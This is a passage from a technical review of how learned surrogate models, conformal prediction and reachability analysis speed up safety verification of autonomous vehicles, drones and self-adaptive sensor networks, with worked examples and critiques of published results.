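where ε is the spread of the margin between repeated runs of the same scenario. If ε is 1 m, this rule selects C from the table above. If ε is only 0.4 m, it selects B, because the chance of passing then changes only where the average margin is very close to zero.

The rule was compared with the smallest-margin rule, the largest-uncertainty rule and random selection. The measure was the difference between the predicted and true chance of passing, averaged over all settings in a grid.

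| Case study | Uncertain quantities | Settings in the grid | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| adaptive controller that has to follow a reference path | two parameters of the controlled system | 40,401 | 29% against smallest margin, 31% against largest uncertainty, 35% against random |
| four drones with scheduled fire-surveillance tasks | wind speed and direction | 16,641 | 10 to 20% against the other rules |
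| aircraft autopilot that has to hold its altitude | roll, pitch, yaw and inertia | 937,692 | 27% against largest uncertainty and random, slight against smallest margin |

In the first study, each method used 450 simulations, about 1% of the grid. The gain of up to 35% is relative, so an average error of 0.10 could fall to 0.065. In the autopilot study, the smallest-margin rule did almost as well because the turbulence caused little variation between runs, as in the example with ε = 0.4 m.

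The surrogate's uncertainty also helped show where its predictions were wrong. When Quindlen and colleagues discarded the 5% of settings with the most uncertain predictions, the average error of the rest fell by 12 to 22% in the first study. The method assumes that repeated runs of a setting produce normally distributed margins, with the same spread at every setting. The researchers made this assumption to keep the method simple and planned to relax it.

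In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Tu, Suo and colleagues divide the scenarios into three regions. Their program, GUARD, labels a scenario "pass" if its predicted chance of passing is at least α, "fail" if its predicted chance of failing is at least α, and "uncertain" otherwise. With α = 0.7, A and B would count as passes, while C, with a 69% chance of passing, would be uncertain. With α = 0.95, B would be uncertain too.

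GUARD chooses the next test by maximising βs − |m|, where m is measured from the pass mark and β is set to 0.5. C also scores highest under this rule. Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten types of scenario, such as a car cutting in or vehicles merging from a slip road. Each type had five adjustable quantities and a budget of 1,000 simulations. A run failed if the vehicle came within a metre of another.

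With α = 0.7, GUARD labelled 94.3% of the scenario space "pass" or "fail". It correctly labelled 58.9% of all failing scenarios, compared with at most 25% for methods that divide the space into boxes and assume one result per box. Of the scenarios GUARD labelled "pass", 5.9% were actually failures, compared with 16 to 24% for the other methods.

These figures are still poor for a safety check. GUARD correctly labelled 58.9% of all failing scenarios, and 70.3% of those for which it gave a definite answer. Together, these figures imply that it labelled roughly a quarter of all failing scenarios as passes and left about a sixth uncertain. A stricter α would reduce the false passes but leave more of the space uncertain.

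Engineers can also use the loop just to find failures. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested a planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a two-lane motorway. They varied both vehicles' speeds and the initial gap between them, and first simulated a full grid of 1,331 combinations. In some of the failures the car left the road, and in the rest the planner could not find a valid solution at the start.

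With Thompson sampling, the search needed fewer than 100 simulations on average to find an example of each kind of failure. This rule draws a random function from the Gaussian process and runs the scenario where that function is worst. A greedier rule tended to keep testing near the first failure it found. Within a limit of 150 simulations, it missed one of the two kinds in five of ten searches with one measure of danger and in two of ten with another.

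Awasthi and colleagues compare a search that stops after finding one failure of each of two kinds with a grid that maps every failure, and conclude that the search needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations. The two kinds account for 52 and 56 of the 1,331 grid points, so simulating the grid points in random order would find both after about 36 simulations on average. The search's reported total of "fewer than 100" simulations therefore does not show that the surrogate is more efficient than random selection.

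With six uncertain quantities and a grid of 19,800 points, one search took 472 simulations to find the rarer kind, while random selection would take about 27 on average. Alternating between the two measures of danger made the search faster and more consistent.

### Selecting configurations in every adaptation cycle

A system in operation has much less time, and the situation changes between checks. Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces*, built DLASeR+, a selection method for these conditions. They tested it on a simulation of a real network of battery-powered sensors that monitors university buildings in Leuven.

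Radio interference and the amount of data vary, so the network keeps adjusting how strongly each sensor transmits and which route its data take. It has 216 configurations with 15 sensors and 4,096 with 37. A verifier estimates each configuration's packet loss, delay and energy use by statistical model checking, which runs a probabilistic model many times. Judging by the reported time savings, verifying all 4,096 takes about 11 minutes.

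DLASeR+ uses a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. In each cycle, it predicts which configurations will meet the limits on packet loss and delay, and ranks them by predicted energy use. The verifier checks them in that order until one passes, and the system adopts it. If none passes, the system uses a fallback configuration. The verifier also checks a random 5% of the remaining configurations, and the neural network trains on all the new results.

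Weyns and colleagues tried three combinations of goals and compared the results with verifying every configuration.

| | 15 sensors | 37 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in configurations verified, before the random 5% | 95.7 to 99.2% | 99.5 to 99.98% |
| Average time saved, including the random 5% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| Extra energy use when the goal was to minimise it | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Packet loss when the goal was to minimise it, full check / DLASeR+ | 6.33% / 6.90% | 6.33% / 6.95% |

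The losses were small even though many predictions were wrong. The F1 score, which is 100% when a classifier selects all the suitable configurations and no others, was 57 to 87% for the limits but only 34 to 44% for a goal of keeping energy use close to a set value. The system needs only one good configuration per cycle, and the verifier corrects the neural network whenever it selects a bad one.

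DLASeR+ selects among configurations, which are the system's own options. If it misses a good one, the system wastes some energy or uses the fallback unnecessarily, but the system never adopts a configuration just because the neural network selected it. A car cannot choose which scenario occurs, because that depends on other drivers. If the surrogate misses a dangerous scenario, the car may drive into it. The good results for DLASeR+ are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate can safely select which scenarios to check.

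The results also give little information about individual cycles, because Weyns and colleagues counted a limit as met if the median over 230 cycles was within it. In some cycles, no configuration met the limits. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later system, ML2ASR+, that cut decision time by over 90% with a negligible effect on the goals.

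### Selecting other drivers' intentions

Some driving software selects scenarios during operation. *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that uses a simple simulation instead of a learned surrogate. Twenty times a second, the program compares possible sequences of manoeuvres up to 8 s ahead. For each sequence, it identifies the relevant vehicles and simulates what would happen if they kept or changed lanes without reacting to other traffic.

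If a vehicle causes no danger in this quick test, the program then considers only its most likely intention. It examines the other vehicles' possible intentions in a fuller simulation, in which drivers react to one another. Five relevant vehicles with three possible intentions each give 243 combinations, but if only two vehicles fail the quick test, nine remain. Zhang and colleagues tested the program in simulation and with sensor data from a real vehicle. They report that the quick test identifies many dangerous cases, but they do not claim that it finds them all.

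Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty*, start from a neural network that predicts several possible movements for each road user. Their program groups predictions that call for the same response. If a pedestrian might cross either in front of the car or behind it, for example, the two predictions belong in different groups, because the car's planned path runs between them. From each group, the program keeps the prediction with the highest value of

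collision probability + λ × probability that the prediction comes true,

where λ is a weight that engineers choose. The second term keeps the program from planning only for unlikely dangers. The planner then prepares a response to each selected prediction but postpones choosing between them until it expects to know which one is right.

The program must group the predictions before it has a new plan, so it uses the previous cycle's plan and assumes the new one will be similar. This assumption is weakest in an emergency, when the car may have to change its plan abruptly. Bouzidi and colleagues also expect a plan that avoids the selected prediction will probably avoid the rest of its group, but they do not prove it.

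Neither program verifies the scenarios it leaves out. Either could still plan trajectories for the set-based check of Pek and colleagues, which covers every lawful movement by other road users. A missed scenario would then lead to an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre instead of a collision, as long as those road users stayed within the assumed limits.

### What happens to the scenarios nobody ran

A scenario that nobody selected has not been verified, however low its predicted chance of failure. Skipping scenarios is most dangerous when the surrogate is overconfident. Suppose the model had given C an uncertainty of 0.4 m instead of 2 m. C's implied chance of failure would be 0.006 instead of 0.31, and none of the three rules would select it. C would go from most urgent to least urgent, and the mistake would go uncorrected because nobody would run the scenario.

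Standard Gaussian processes can easily make this kind of error because, as Winkelmann and colleagues point out, the usual kernels determine uncertainty mainly from the distance to the nearest simulations. When a car cuts in, gaps of 10 s and 8 s may give almost the same result, while gaps of 3 s and 1 s give very different ones. Both pairs are 2 s apart, so the kernel treats them alike. If most of the data come from long gaps, the model can greatly underestimate the uncertainty for short gaps, which are the dangerous ones. More flexible models can learn such differences, but Winkelmann and colleagues found Gaussian processes more reliable overall. They also found that the choice of test cases affected accuracy more than the choice of model.

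An initially accurate surrogate can also become outdated. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that run alongside a physical system, notes that developers often validate a surrogate on held-out data and then deploy it with no way to detect when it stops being accurate. Gheibi (2022), in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, addresses this problem in the same kind of sensor network by adding a learning layer that compares new conditions with those the models have learned and updates the models when they differ.

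One remedy for overconfidence is to check some scenarios at random, whatever the surrogate predicts. In the larger sensor network, the random 5% amounts to about 205 configurations per cycle. If 1% of a large set of unselected scenarios were failures, 205 random checks would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were failures, the chance would be about 19%. If all 205 passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and reducing that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. Checking the random 5% already takes about 33 seconds, nearly all of the 33 to 36 seconds that DLASeR+ spends on verification per cycle.

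Importance sampling makes random checks more efficient when failures are rare. The program draws dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. For example, a gust drawn ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) develops this method for robots that plan while moving and certifies the accuracy of the estimated collision probability. The result is still a probability, and its accuracy depends on the simulator.

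Engineers can also make the surrogate more cautious by using a lower bound on the margin, such as m − 2s, instead of m. In the example, the lower bounds are 0 m for A, −0.3 m for B and −3 m for C, so all three would need a simulation. *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses Bayesian optimisation to compute a lower bound on a system's safety performance that holds with a chosen probability. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about how smoothly the margin varies. If C's uncertainty were wrongly set at 0.4 m, its lower bound would be +0.2 m and C would pass without a simulation. Doubling every s would catch this error, but engineers don't know in advance what factor is enough, and a larger factor leaves more scenarios to simulate. Conformal prediction can set the factor from held-out examples.

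The strongest remedy is to verify whole regions of scenarios instead of single points. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) divides the possible starting states of a learned model of a camera-based system into cells. For each cell, it computes a set that contains every trajectory starting there. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does every starting state in the cell, including those nobody simulated. A cell stays "unknown" if it contains both passing and failing states, or if the computed set is too loose to decide.

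Checking every cell can take a lot of computing time. The verifier often can't reach a verdict on large cells because the sets it computes grow too loose over several steps, but smaller cells mean more checks. Dividing each of five uncertain quantities into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells, which would take nearly 17 minutes to check at 10 ms each. A surrogate can help by choosing which cells the verifier checks first. Any cells left when time runs out keep the verdict "not shown to be safe", so a poor surrogate makes the system more cautious without making the check unsound.

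## Can a learned model answer in place of the verifier?

When a surrogate only chooses which cells to check, the verifier still gives every verdict. Engineers who need faster answers can let a learned model take over part of the check itself. They can train a neural network to predict the verifier's verdict, so that the verifier no longer has to run during operation, but the prediction may be wrong. They can also learn a model of the system, or of a part that nobody can describe with equations, such as a camera, and run the verifier on that model. The verdict can then be a proof, but only about the model, and the system may behave differently.

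### A network trained on the verifier's verdicts

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues replaced a verifier for hybrid systems with a small neural network in *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (2019). They drew thousands of random states and labelled each one "positive" if the system could reach an unsafe state from it within the horizon, and "negative" otherwise. If a state fully determines the system's future, one simulation is enough to label it. For systems with many possible futures, they used dReal, a solver that works to within a small numerical tolerance. They then trained a network with three layers of ten neurons to predict the label from the state.

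All the slow work happens before deployment. During operation, the program only evaluates the network, which takes about as long for a water tank with three variables as for a helicopter with 29.

The training labels can be no more accurate than the verifier that produces them. In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) label a case as a violation when the verifier cannot decide it, so the network learns to predict violations in cases that may be safe.

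On five simulated systems, the network's answer matched that of the simulation or solver for 99.58% of test states. A car that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.42% would mean about 150 wrong answers an hour. A false alarm causes an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre, but a missed violation can cause a collision. The designers therefore need to know how much to trust each answer.

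### From past errors to a bound

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to bound a learned model's error. Suppose a network predicts the safety margin in metres, like the surrogates used to choose scenarios. The engineers set aside 999 situations not used in training, compute the true margin for each, and record the prediction's error. For a bound that a new error will exceed at most 1% of the time, they take the 990th smallest of the 999 errors.

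The reason is a matter of counting. Together with the new error, there are 1,000 errors. If the new situation comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the bound. In general, with n held-out errors and a miss rate of ε, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

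k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the 990th smallest error is 1.5 m. If the network predicts a margin of 4 m, the interval runs from 2.5 to 5.5 m and the plan passes. If it predicts 1 m, the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5 m, so the verdict is "not shown to be safe".

The calculation works for any network, because a less accurate network gets a wider interval. It does not require errors to follow a normal distribution, but it does assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out and new situations is equally likely. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions in operation differ from those in the held-out data.

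Lower miss rates require more held-out examples. If k is larger than n, no finite bound exists, so a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 examples and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. If the verifier takes 10 s per example, labelling 999,999 examples would take one processor 116 days.

The 99% guarantee holds on average over situations like the held-out ones, not for the particular situation the car is in now. Suppose 5% of situations involve another car cutting in, and the bound always holds in the others. The bound could then fail in one cut-in out of five and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. The 99% is also an average over the choice of held-out examples. With 999 of them, roughly one set in twenty gives a bound whose true miss rate is about 1.6% or more.

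*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average over all behaviours with a separate average for each type of manoeuvre. In its example, a vehicle at a junction may turn left, turn right or drive straight on, and only driving straight on breaks the safety requirement. A single interval for all three is too wide to be useful, and good predictions for common manoeuvres can hide poor ones for a rare manoeuvre. The method uses a generative model to produce possible trajectories, sorts them by manoeuvre, and calibrates an interval for each type. In four case studies, these intervals were considerably tighter than a single one.

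This gives a guarantee for every type of manoeuvre, but each type needs enough examples of its own. If cut-ins make up 5% of 999 held-out situations, there are only about 50 of them, which is too few for any bound with a 1% miss rate.

### Rejecting doubtful answers

Bortolussi and colleagues' network predicts a label instead of a distance, so they measure how badly a label fits a state. The score is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the label. They compute it for the true label of every held-out state and compare the scores of new answers with the held-out scores.

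Suppose that each state has a score that is higher when its label fits worse, and that among 999 held-out states, 299 score at least 0.03, four at least 0.40, two at least 0.60 and one at least 0.97. The credibility of an answer for a new state is the share of all 1,000 states, including the new one, whose labels fit at least as badly as that answer. Confidence is one minus the credibility of the opposite label.

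| Predicted probability of a violation | Answer | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | no violation | 300/1000 = 0.300 | 1 − 2/1000 = 0.998 |
| 0.40 | no violation | 5/1000 = 0.005 | 1 − 3/1000 = 0.997 |

Confidence hardly differs between the two answers, because an accurate network produces very few large scores for comparison. Credibility falls sharply, because a fit as poor as 0.40 is rare among the held-out states. The program learns a threshold for each measure from the network's mistakes on held-out data, and rejects any answer whose confidence or credibility is below its threshold. This test takes 0.3 to 2 ms per state.

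The rejected states also show where the network needs more training. Bortolussi and colleagues drew hundreds of thousands of new states, kept only those whose answers the program rejected, labelled them like the first ones, and added them to the training and held-out sets. One round took from ten minutes to about two and a quarter hours. The table gives averages over five runs with 10,000 test states per system.

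| System | Wrong answers, before / after retraining | Answers rejected, before / after | Missed violations that passed the filter, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| spiking neuron | 41.8 / 8.2 | 5.68% / 1.16% | 0 / 0 |
| artificial pancreas | 51.2 / 10.8 | 6.23% / 1.02% | 0 / 0.2 |
| helicopter | 82.0 / 22.8 | 9.88% / 2.74% | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| water tanks | 18.2 / 3.8 | 5.97% / 0.70% | 0 / 0 |
| cruise control | 15.2 / 3.8 | 3.46% / 0.51% | 0 / 0 |

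Most of the improvement came from the choice of states. When Bortolussi and colleagues added the same number of random states instead, the program still rejected 3.9 to 7.2% of answers.

The last column of the table matters most for safety, and it did not improve. Over all five runs, the filter let through one missed violation before retraining and seven afterwards. These counts are too small to establish a trend, but they show that a network can make fewer mistakes overall without making fewer dangerous, undetected ones. For a car that runs ten checks a second, seven in 250,000 answers would be about one an hour. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the test states were random and a car in normal traffic spends little time near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

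Bortolussi and colleagues argued that the guarantee still holds after retraining, because they add uncertain states to the training and held-out sets in the same way. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, concluded that it does not, and the counting argument supports them. The held-out examples have to resemble the situations that the system will meet, but after retraining they contain too many difficult ones. In their tests, coverage, which was meant to be 95%, rose after retraining because the network had improved on its weakest cases. That is good evidence for the systems they tested, but the theorem no longer guarantees the coverage.

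The 2021 work mainly deals with a more realistic problem, in which the monitor receives only noisy measurements of some variables, not the exact state as in the earlier work. Cairoli and colleagues compared a single network that predicts the verdict directly from recent measurements with a pair of networks, one that reconstructs the states and one that predicts the verdict from them. On average over six systems, the pair rejected 9% of answers and the single network 11%. Retraining lowered these figures to 6% and 8%.

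The results behind these averages vary widely between systems. For a helicopter with only its altitude measured, the filter caught every wrong answer. For an inverted pendulum, the monitor received only a noisy measure of the total energy, which is the same for many different positions and speeds, so it could not recover the pendulum's exact state. The pair of networks missed 91 violations in 10,000 test cases, and the filter caught only 81 of them. After retraining, the filter still failed to catch six of 69 missed violations.

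### From single states to whole regions

A network that labels single states cannot verify safety across a range of conditions, such as every wind speed up to 15 m/s. A learned model of the safety margin can do so if its error never exceeds a known limit δ. If the predicted margin stays above δ throughout a region, every scenario in that region is safe. It is usually impossible to establish such a limit for a black box, so *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses an error limit that holds with a chosen probability.

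*Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) extended this work and tested it on more systems. The program simulates random scenarios from a region, fits a model to half of them, and uses the other half to compute a conformal bound d. An optimiser then finds the lowest and highest margins that the model predicts anywhere in the region. The program labels the region "safe" if the lowest margin is still positive after subtracting d, and "unsafe" if the highest is still negative after adding d. Otherwise it splits the region and starts again with new simulations.

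The program left at most 0.8% of any parameter space undecided. For an F-16 fighter pulling up from a dive, for example, it labelled 43.5% of the starting conditions safe and 56.1% unsafe. But up to one scenario in twenty in a "safe" region may fail, because Qin and colleagues chose a 95% level.

The labels matched a dense grid of simulations poorly in one case, an autopilot that must keep an F-16 from hitting the ground. The margin varied erratically with the starting conditions, and the model fitted the majority of scenarios, which were failures. It therefore labelled 96.1% of the space unsafe. That error is cautious, but Qin and colleagues warn that if the simulations miss a few rare failures, the model may be too optimistic and the program may label a region that contains them "safe".

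They also state that the method can provide any level of guarantee with any number of simulations, because a poor model just gets a wider interval. This is true only if the interval may be infinitely wide. Their tests on a simulated diabetes patient used ten simulations per region. Holding out half of them gives five errors, and a new error has only a five in six (83%) chance of being no larger than the largest of those. Even with all ten held out, the chance would be 91%, so the 95% level they report for these regions does not follow from the method. Most of the other tests used 100 simulations per region, and the 50 held-out errors this gives are enough for a 95% bound.

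### A learned camera inside the proof

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* replaces only the camera with a learned model, because no equation gives the image that a vision-based controller receives at a given position and speed. The researchers train a network to generate a 96 × 96 pixel image from the state. The verifier can then propagate a set of states through this network, the controller and the ordinary equations of motion.

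Earlier learned cameras also took random numbers as input to make the images more varied. These inputs make verification harder because the verifier has to cover every value they can take. In tests on four systems, removing them narrowed the computed range of safety margins by a factor of about 1.8 to 64.

The generated images can be inaccurate in places, as long as the controller reacts to them as it would to real ones. Training therefore gives more weight to pixels that influence the controller and penalises any difference between its reactions to the generated and original images. In a test where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, this penalty cut the average error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1.

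A "safe" verdict proves that the loop with the learned camera is safe. To estimate how much this loop differs from the original, the researchers ran both from the same starting states. The paths differed by less than 1% of the range of the state variables in three simple control tasks, and by 4.45% for a car braking behind a stationary vehicle. The proofs do not account for these differences, so a car that stops a few centimetres short of the obstacle in the model might hit it in reality. The researchers suggest bounding the deviation statistically, possibly with conformal prediction, but leave this to future work.

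### A network that computes reachable sets

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces only the slowest step of a set-based check with a neural network. The network takes the ranges of a vehicle's six state variables and two control inputs, and predicts the ranges of the state variables one time step later. The program feeds each prediction back into the network to get the ranges for the following step. It then tests whether the vehicle could leave the road or overlap with another vehicle, as an ordinary set-based check does.

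The network learned from a million examples computed by NNV, a conventional verification tool. It takes about 0.1 s per step, while NNV takes about 10 s.

The network's sets are not sound over-approximations. After one step, they covered on average 98.6% of the area of positions that NNV computed. After five steps, coverage fell to 95.1% because errors carry over from each step to the next. The training does not push the network towards over-approximation, since it penalises a range that is too narrow no more than one that is too wide.

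In the example of the robot and the wall, the interval of possible positions two seconds ahead was 2.6 m wide. If a network left out 5% of it at the front, the interval would end 13 cm too soon, and the check would return "safe" for a wall within those 13 cm. Some of the missing area may be unreachable, because the program simplifies NNV's results to plain ranges, which are larger than the original sets, but there is no proof that all of it is.

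Fan and colleagues report that the network and NNV gave the same safety verdict in all 100 trials with one vehicle and all 100 with two. Even if the 200 trials were a random sample of driving situations, the verdicts could still differ in up to 1.5% of situations, at 95% confidence. Trials in which the vehicle stays well clear of any limit provide little evidence, because a predicted set that is slightly too small would give the same verdict. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong verdicts. Enlarging each predicted range by a conformal bound would give the sets a stated coverage rate but would not make them sound.

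### What a faster answer is worth

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, distinguishes formal guarantees of safety from statistical and purely empirical evidence. A sound check provides a formal guarantee about its model, a conformal bound provides statistical evidence, and the agreement between Fan and colleagues' network and NNV is empirical evidence. The survey finds little formal support for long tasks that involve physical contact, and reports that methods that intervene when a robot is uncertain are immature. It also points out that a valid plan can lead to unsafe movements. A learned model that approves a robot's plan in advance therefore cannot replace checks during the movement, even if it approves only valid plans.

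If an exact check can finish in time, replacing it with a network gives up a proof and gains little. If no exact check is fast enough, the system may otherwise have no warning, and a network that answers within 2 ms and is wrong once in thousands of cases can prevent many accidents. However, those errors can occur in any state, and the error rate does not identify which states. A sound check fails only when its model or measurements are wrong, and engineers can look for those faults.

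Some designs use both, accepting the network's answer unless the filter rejects it and running the exact check if it does. Suppose the exact check takes 1 s, and the filter rejects 2.74% of answers, as it did for the helicopter after retraining. The average time per answer is then about 29 ms. But a single answer can take a second, and rejections are most likely when the system is near danger. A system that cannot wait that long has to treat a rejected answer as "not shown to be safe" and start its fallback. The design is also unsound, because a wrong answer that passes the filter never reaches the exact check.

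Soundness requires an exact check before every "safe" verdict, but a fast model can still save time by ranking the candidates first, as DLASeR+ did for the sensor network. Suppose a planner proposes 20 manoeuvres, only one of which is safe, and each exact check takes 33 ms. Checking them one by one can take 660 ms. If a network first ranks all 20, at 1 ms each, and puts the safe one at the top, the ranking and a single exact check take 53 ms in total. If the network ranks them badly, the car only loses time or carries out its fallback unnecessarily.

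The work on learned cameras provides evidence for this second design. Its program had 400 s to sort as many starting states as possible into safe and unsafe for systems with two variables, and 800 s for systems with four. A Gaussian process, fitted to 1,000 quick simulations, predicted where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lay. Every verdict came from the verifier, but the program used the predictions to choose which cells to verify first, and it split a cell without verifying it if the prediction was too uncertain.

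The table shows the share of starting states that were still undecided at the end. For the last column, the program also ran short simulations to find which variable most influenced the controller's actions, and split most cells along that variable instead of along every variable.

| System | Verifier alone | Gaussian process chooses the order | Gaussian process and guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
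| car climbing a hill (2 variables) | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| pendulum (2 variables) | 22.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| pole balanced on a cart (4 variables) | 27.5% | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| braking car (4 variables) | 87.2% | 80.6% | 55.6% |

Choosing where to split made a large difference in three of the four systems, but choosing the order helped only a little. For the braking car, more than half of the starting states were still undecided after more than 13 minutes. Most of the looseness in the computed sets, between 67 and 78% on average, came from propagating them through the learned camera and the controller, and no choice of cells removes that entirely. Another verifier was over ten times faster but computed looser sets, and it decided nothing for the pendulum and the pole, even after checking tens of thousands of cells.

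## What does each check cost, and how can it meet its deadline?

Verifying a braking car's starting states before deployment can take 13 minutes, but a car that replans ten times a second needs each result within about 0.1 s. A check during operation is much smaller, though its duration still varies with the situation while the deadline stays the same.

### What makes a check slow

The computation each check needs depends mainly on the size of the model, the length of the horizon, the number of surrounding objects and the number of options to verify.

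Models built from several parts grow fastest. If n parts run side by side and each has m states, the model has mⁿ states. In *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gerasimou (2016) models each sensor of the underwater vehicle with five states, so three sensors give 125 states and six give 15,625. Gerasimou also cites a cloud service with only eight server, web and database instances, whose model has about 176 trillion states.

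Total verification time grows in proportion to the number of configurations to check. If the vehicle's controller needed 10 ms to verify one configuration, all 147 combinations of speed and sensors would take about 1.5 s, which is within its limit of 2 s. With six sensors, the number of ways to choose the active ones rises from seven to 63. The same 21 speeds then give 1,323 combinations, which would take about 13 s even if each configuration of the larger model still took only 10 ms to verify.

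For cars, the computation a check needs depends mostly on the horizon and the number of road users. Gruber and Althoff divide a horizon of 1.7 s into 17 intervals and use three models of how a road user can move, so a full check computes 51 sets per road user. They note that a busy city junction can have from a few road users to more than 100, many of them pedestrians and cyclists. The number of sets can therefore rise from about 150 to more than 5,000 between one street and the next.

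If a verdict arrives late, the car has to start its fallback manoeuvre, just as it would after a failed check. Designers therefore need to know the longest time a check can take. Suppose a check must finish within 100 ms and usually takes 20 ms, but one check in a thousand takes 200 ms. A car that runs ten checks a second would then brake unnecessarily about every 100 seconds, even though the average check takes only about 20 ms.

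Published timings are often only averages, but *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) also reports the longest time. A monitoring program ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 computer (about $55) in an autonomous vehicle during a two-hour drive. New sensor data arrived 85 times a second, which left 11.76 ms to evaluate 60 formulas, such as limits on following distance and collision probability. Each round took 9.57 ms on average, and the longest of the 612,000 rounds took 11.09 ms. No round missed its deadline, but with only two hours of data, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 misses an hour (at 95% confidence).

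This task needs less computation than a new proof because the program does not compute a reachable set. It calculates how far signals are from their limits and uses random samples for the probabilistic formulas. The amount of computation is also almost the same in every round, whatever the traffic. Quansah and Bonnah found the same timings on empty motorways as at congested junctions. By contrast, the time for a set-based proof depends on how many road users are nearby and how close they might come.

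### Reusing the sets from the previous cycle

Gruber and Althoff designed an anytime algorithm for such proofs. After a short start-up phase, the car can interrupt it at any moment and still get a valid result, which becomes more precise if the algorithm has more time. The algorithm uses three models of a road user's movement:

- The coarsest model limits only the speed, so the road user could be anywhere in a disc around its current position.
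- A finer model also limits acceleration.
- The most expensive model assumes that the road user follows its lane.

As in the Cadillac tests, the program can combine the models by keeping only the positions that all of them allow. In each cycle, it carries out four steps for every road user:

1. It tests whether its assumptions about the road user have changed. If they have not, it shifts the sets from the previous cycle by one interval, so the set for 0.2 to 0.3 s ahead becomes the set for 0.1 to 0.2 s ahead. Only the last interval has no old set, and there the program starts with the entire plane.
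2. It tests whether each set overlaps the region that the automated car may occupy in the same interval.
3. Where they overlap, it computes a new set with the coarsest model, keeps only the part that the old and new sets share, and tests again. It continues with the finer models until the overlap disappears or no models are left.
4. If time remains, it also computes the sets it has skipped, so that the next cycle can reuse tighter ones.

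The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, never reverses or exceeds 24 m/s, and can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s². Starting at 0 m, it could be anywhere between 25 and 71 m after three seconds. One second later, the sensors measure its position as 20 m and its speed as still 20 m/s. The moment for which the 25–71 m range was calculated is now two seconds away.

| Set for that moment | Possible positions |
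|---|---|
| reused from the first check | 25 to 71 m |
| new, coarsest model | −28 to 68 m |
| new, with the acceleration limit | 44 to 67 m |

If the automated car plans to be between 15 and 20 m at that moment, the reused set shows that the two cannot collide, so the program computes nothing new. If it plans to be between 30 and 35 m, both the reused set and the coarsest model leave an overlap, which only the acceleration limit removes.

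Reusing the old sets is sound for the same reason that a stored fallback stays verified. As long as the assumptions hold, a new measurement can only rule out positions. But if the other car accelerates to 27 m/s, it could be beyond 71 m, outside the old set. The program then raises the speed limit it assumes for that driver, discards all the old sets for that car and starts every interval with the entire plane.

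Interrupting the computation can make the result too cautious but never unsound, because every set is an over-approximation from the start. Gruber and Althoff contrast this with simulation, where a program that runs short of time has to run fewer simulations or leave out some road users, both of which make the car less safe.

The algorithm was compared with a standard version that uses every model to compute every set. Both ran on a single thread of a laptop processor, in two scenarios from a public collection of motion-planning problems.

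| | Left turn at a junction | Lane change on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | 3 | 2 |
| Speed-up for each vehicle | 33.6, 28.4 and 3.4 | 43.8 and 50.4 |
| Overall speed-up | 7.9 | 47.4 |
| Total time | 12 ms | 3 ms |

These figures imply that the standard version took about 95 ms at the junction and 140 ms on the motorway. New measurements arrived every 100 ms, so the standard version would barely have finished in time at the junction and would have been late on the motorway.

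The speed-up was smaller at the junction because one of the three vehicles required the lane-following model. For this model, the program must first find the lanes the vehicle can reach, which takes as long for one interval as for all 17. If the standard check takes about the same time for each vehicle, the vehicle that required this model accounted for about 9 of the 12 ms. Overlap tests also took time, since the program represents the sets as polygons and tests them again after each model.

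The timings show how much time the algorithm can save, but they do not show that it always meets a deadline. They are averages over ten runs, and they exclude the refinement in step 4 because the program stopped as soon as it had verified the plan. They also exclude the time needed to compute the automated car's own region, which took nearly all of the 4.2 s in the test drives with the Cadillac.

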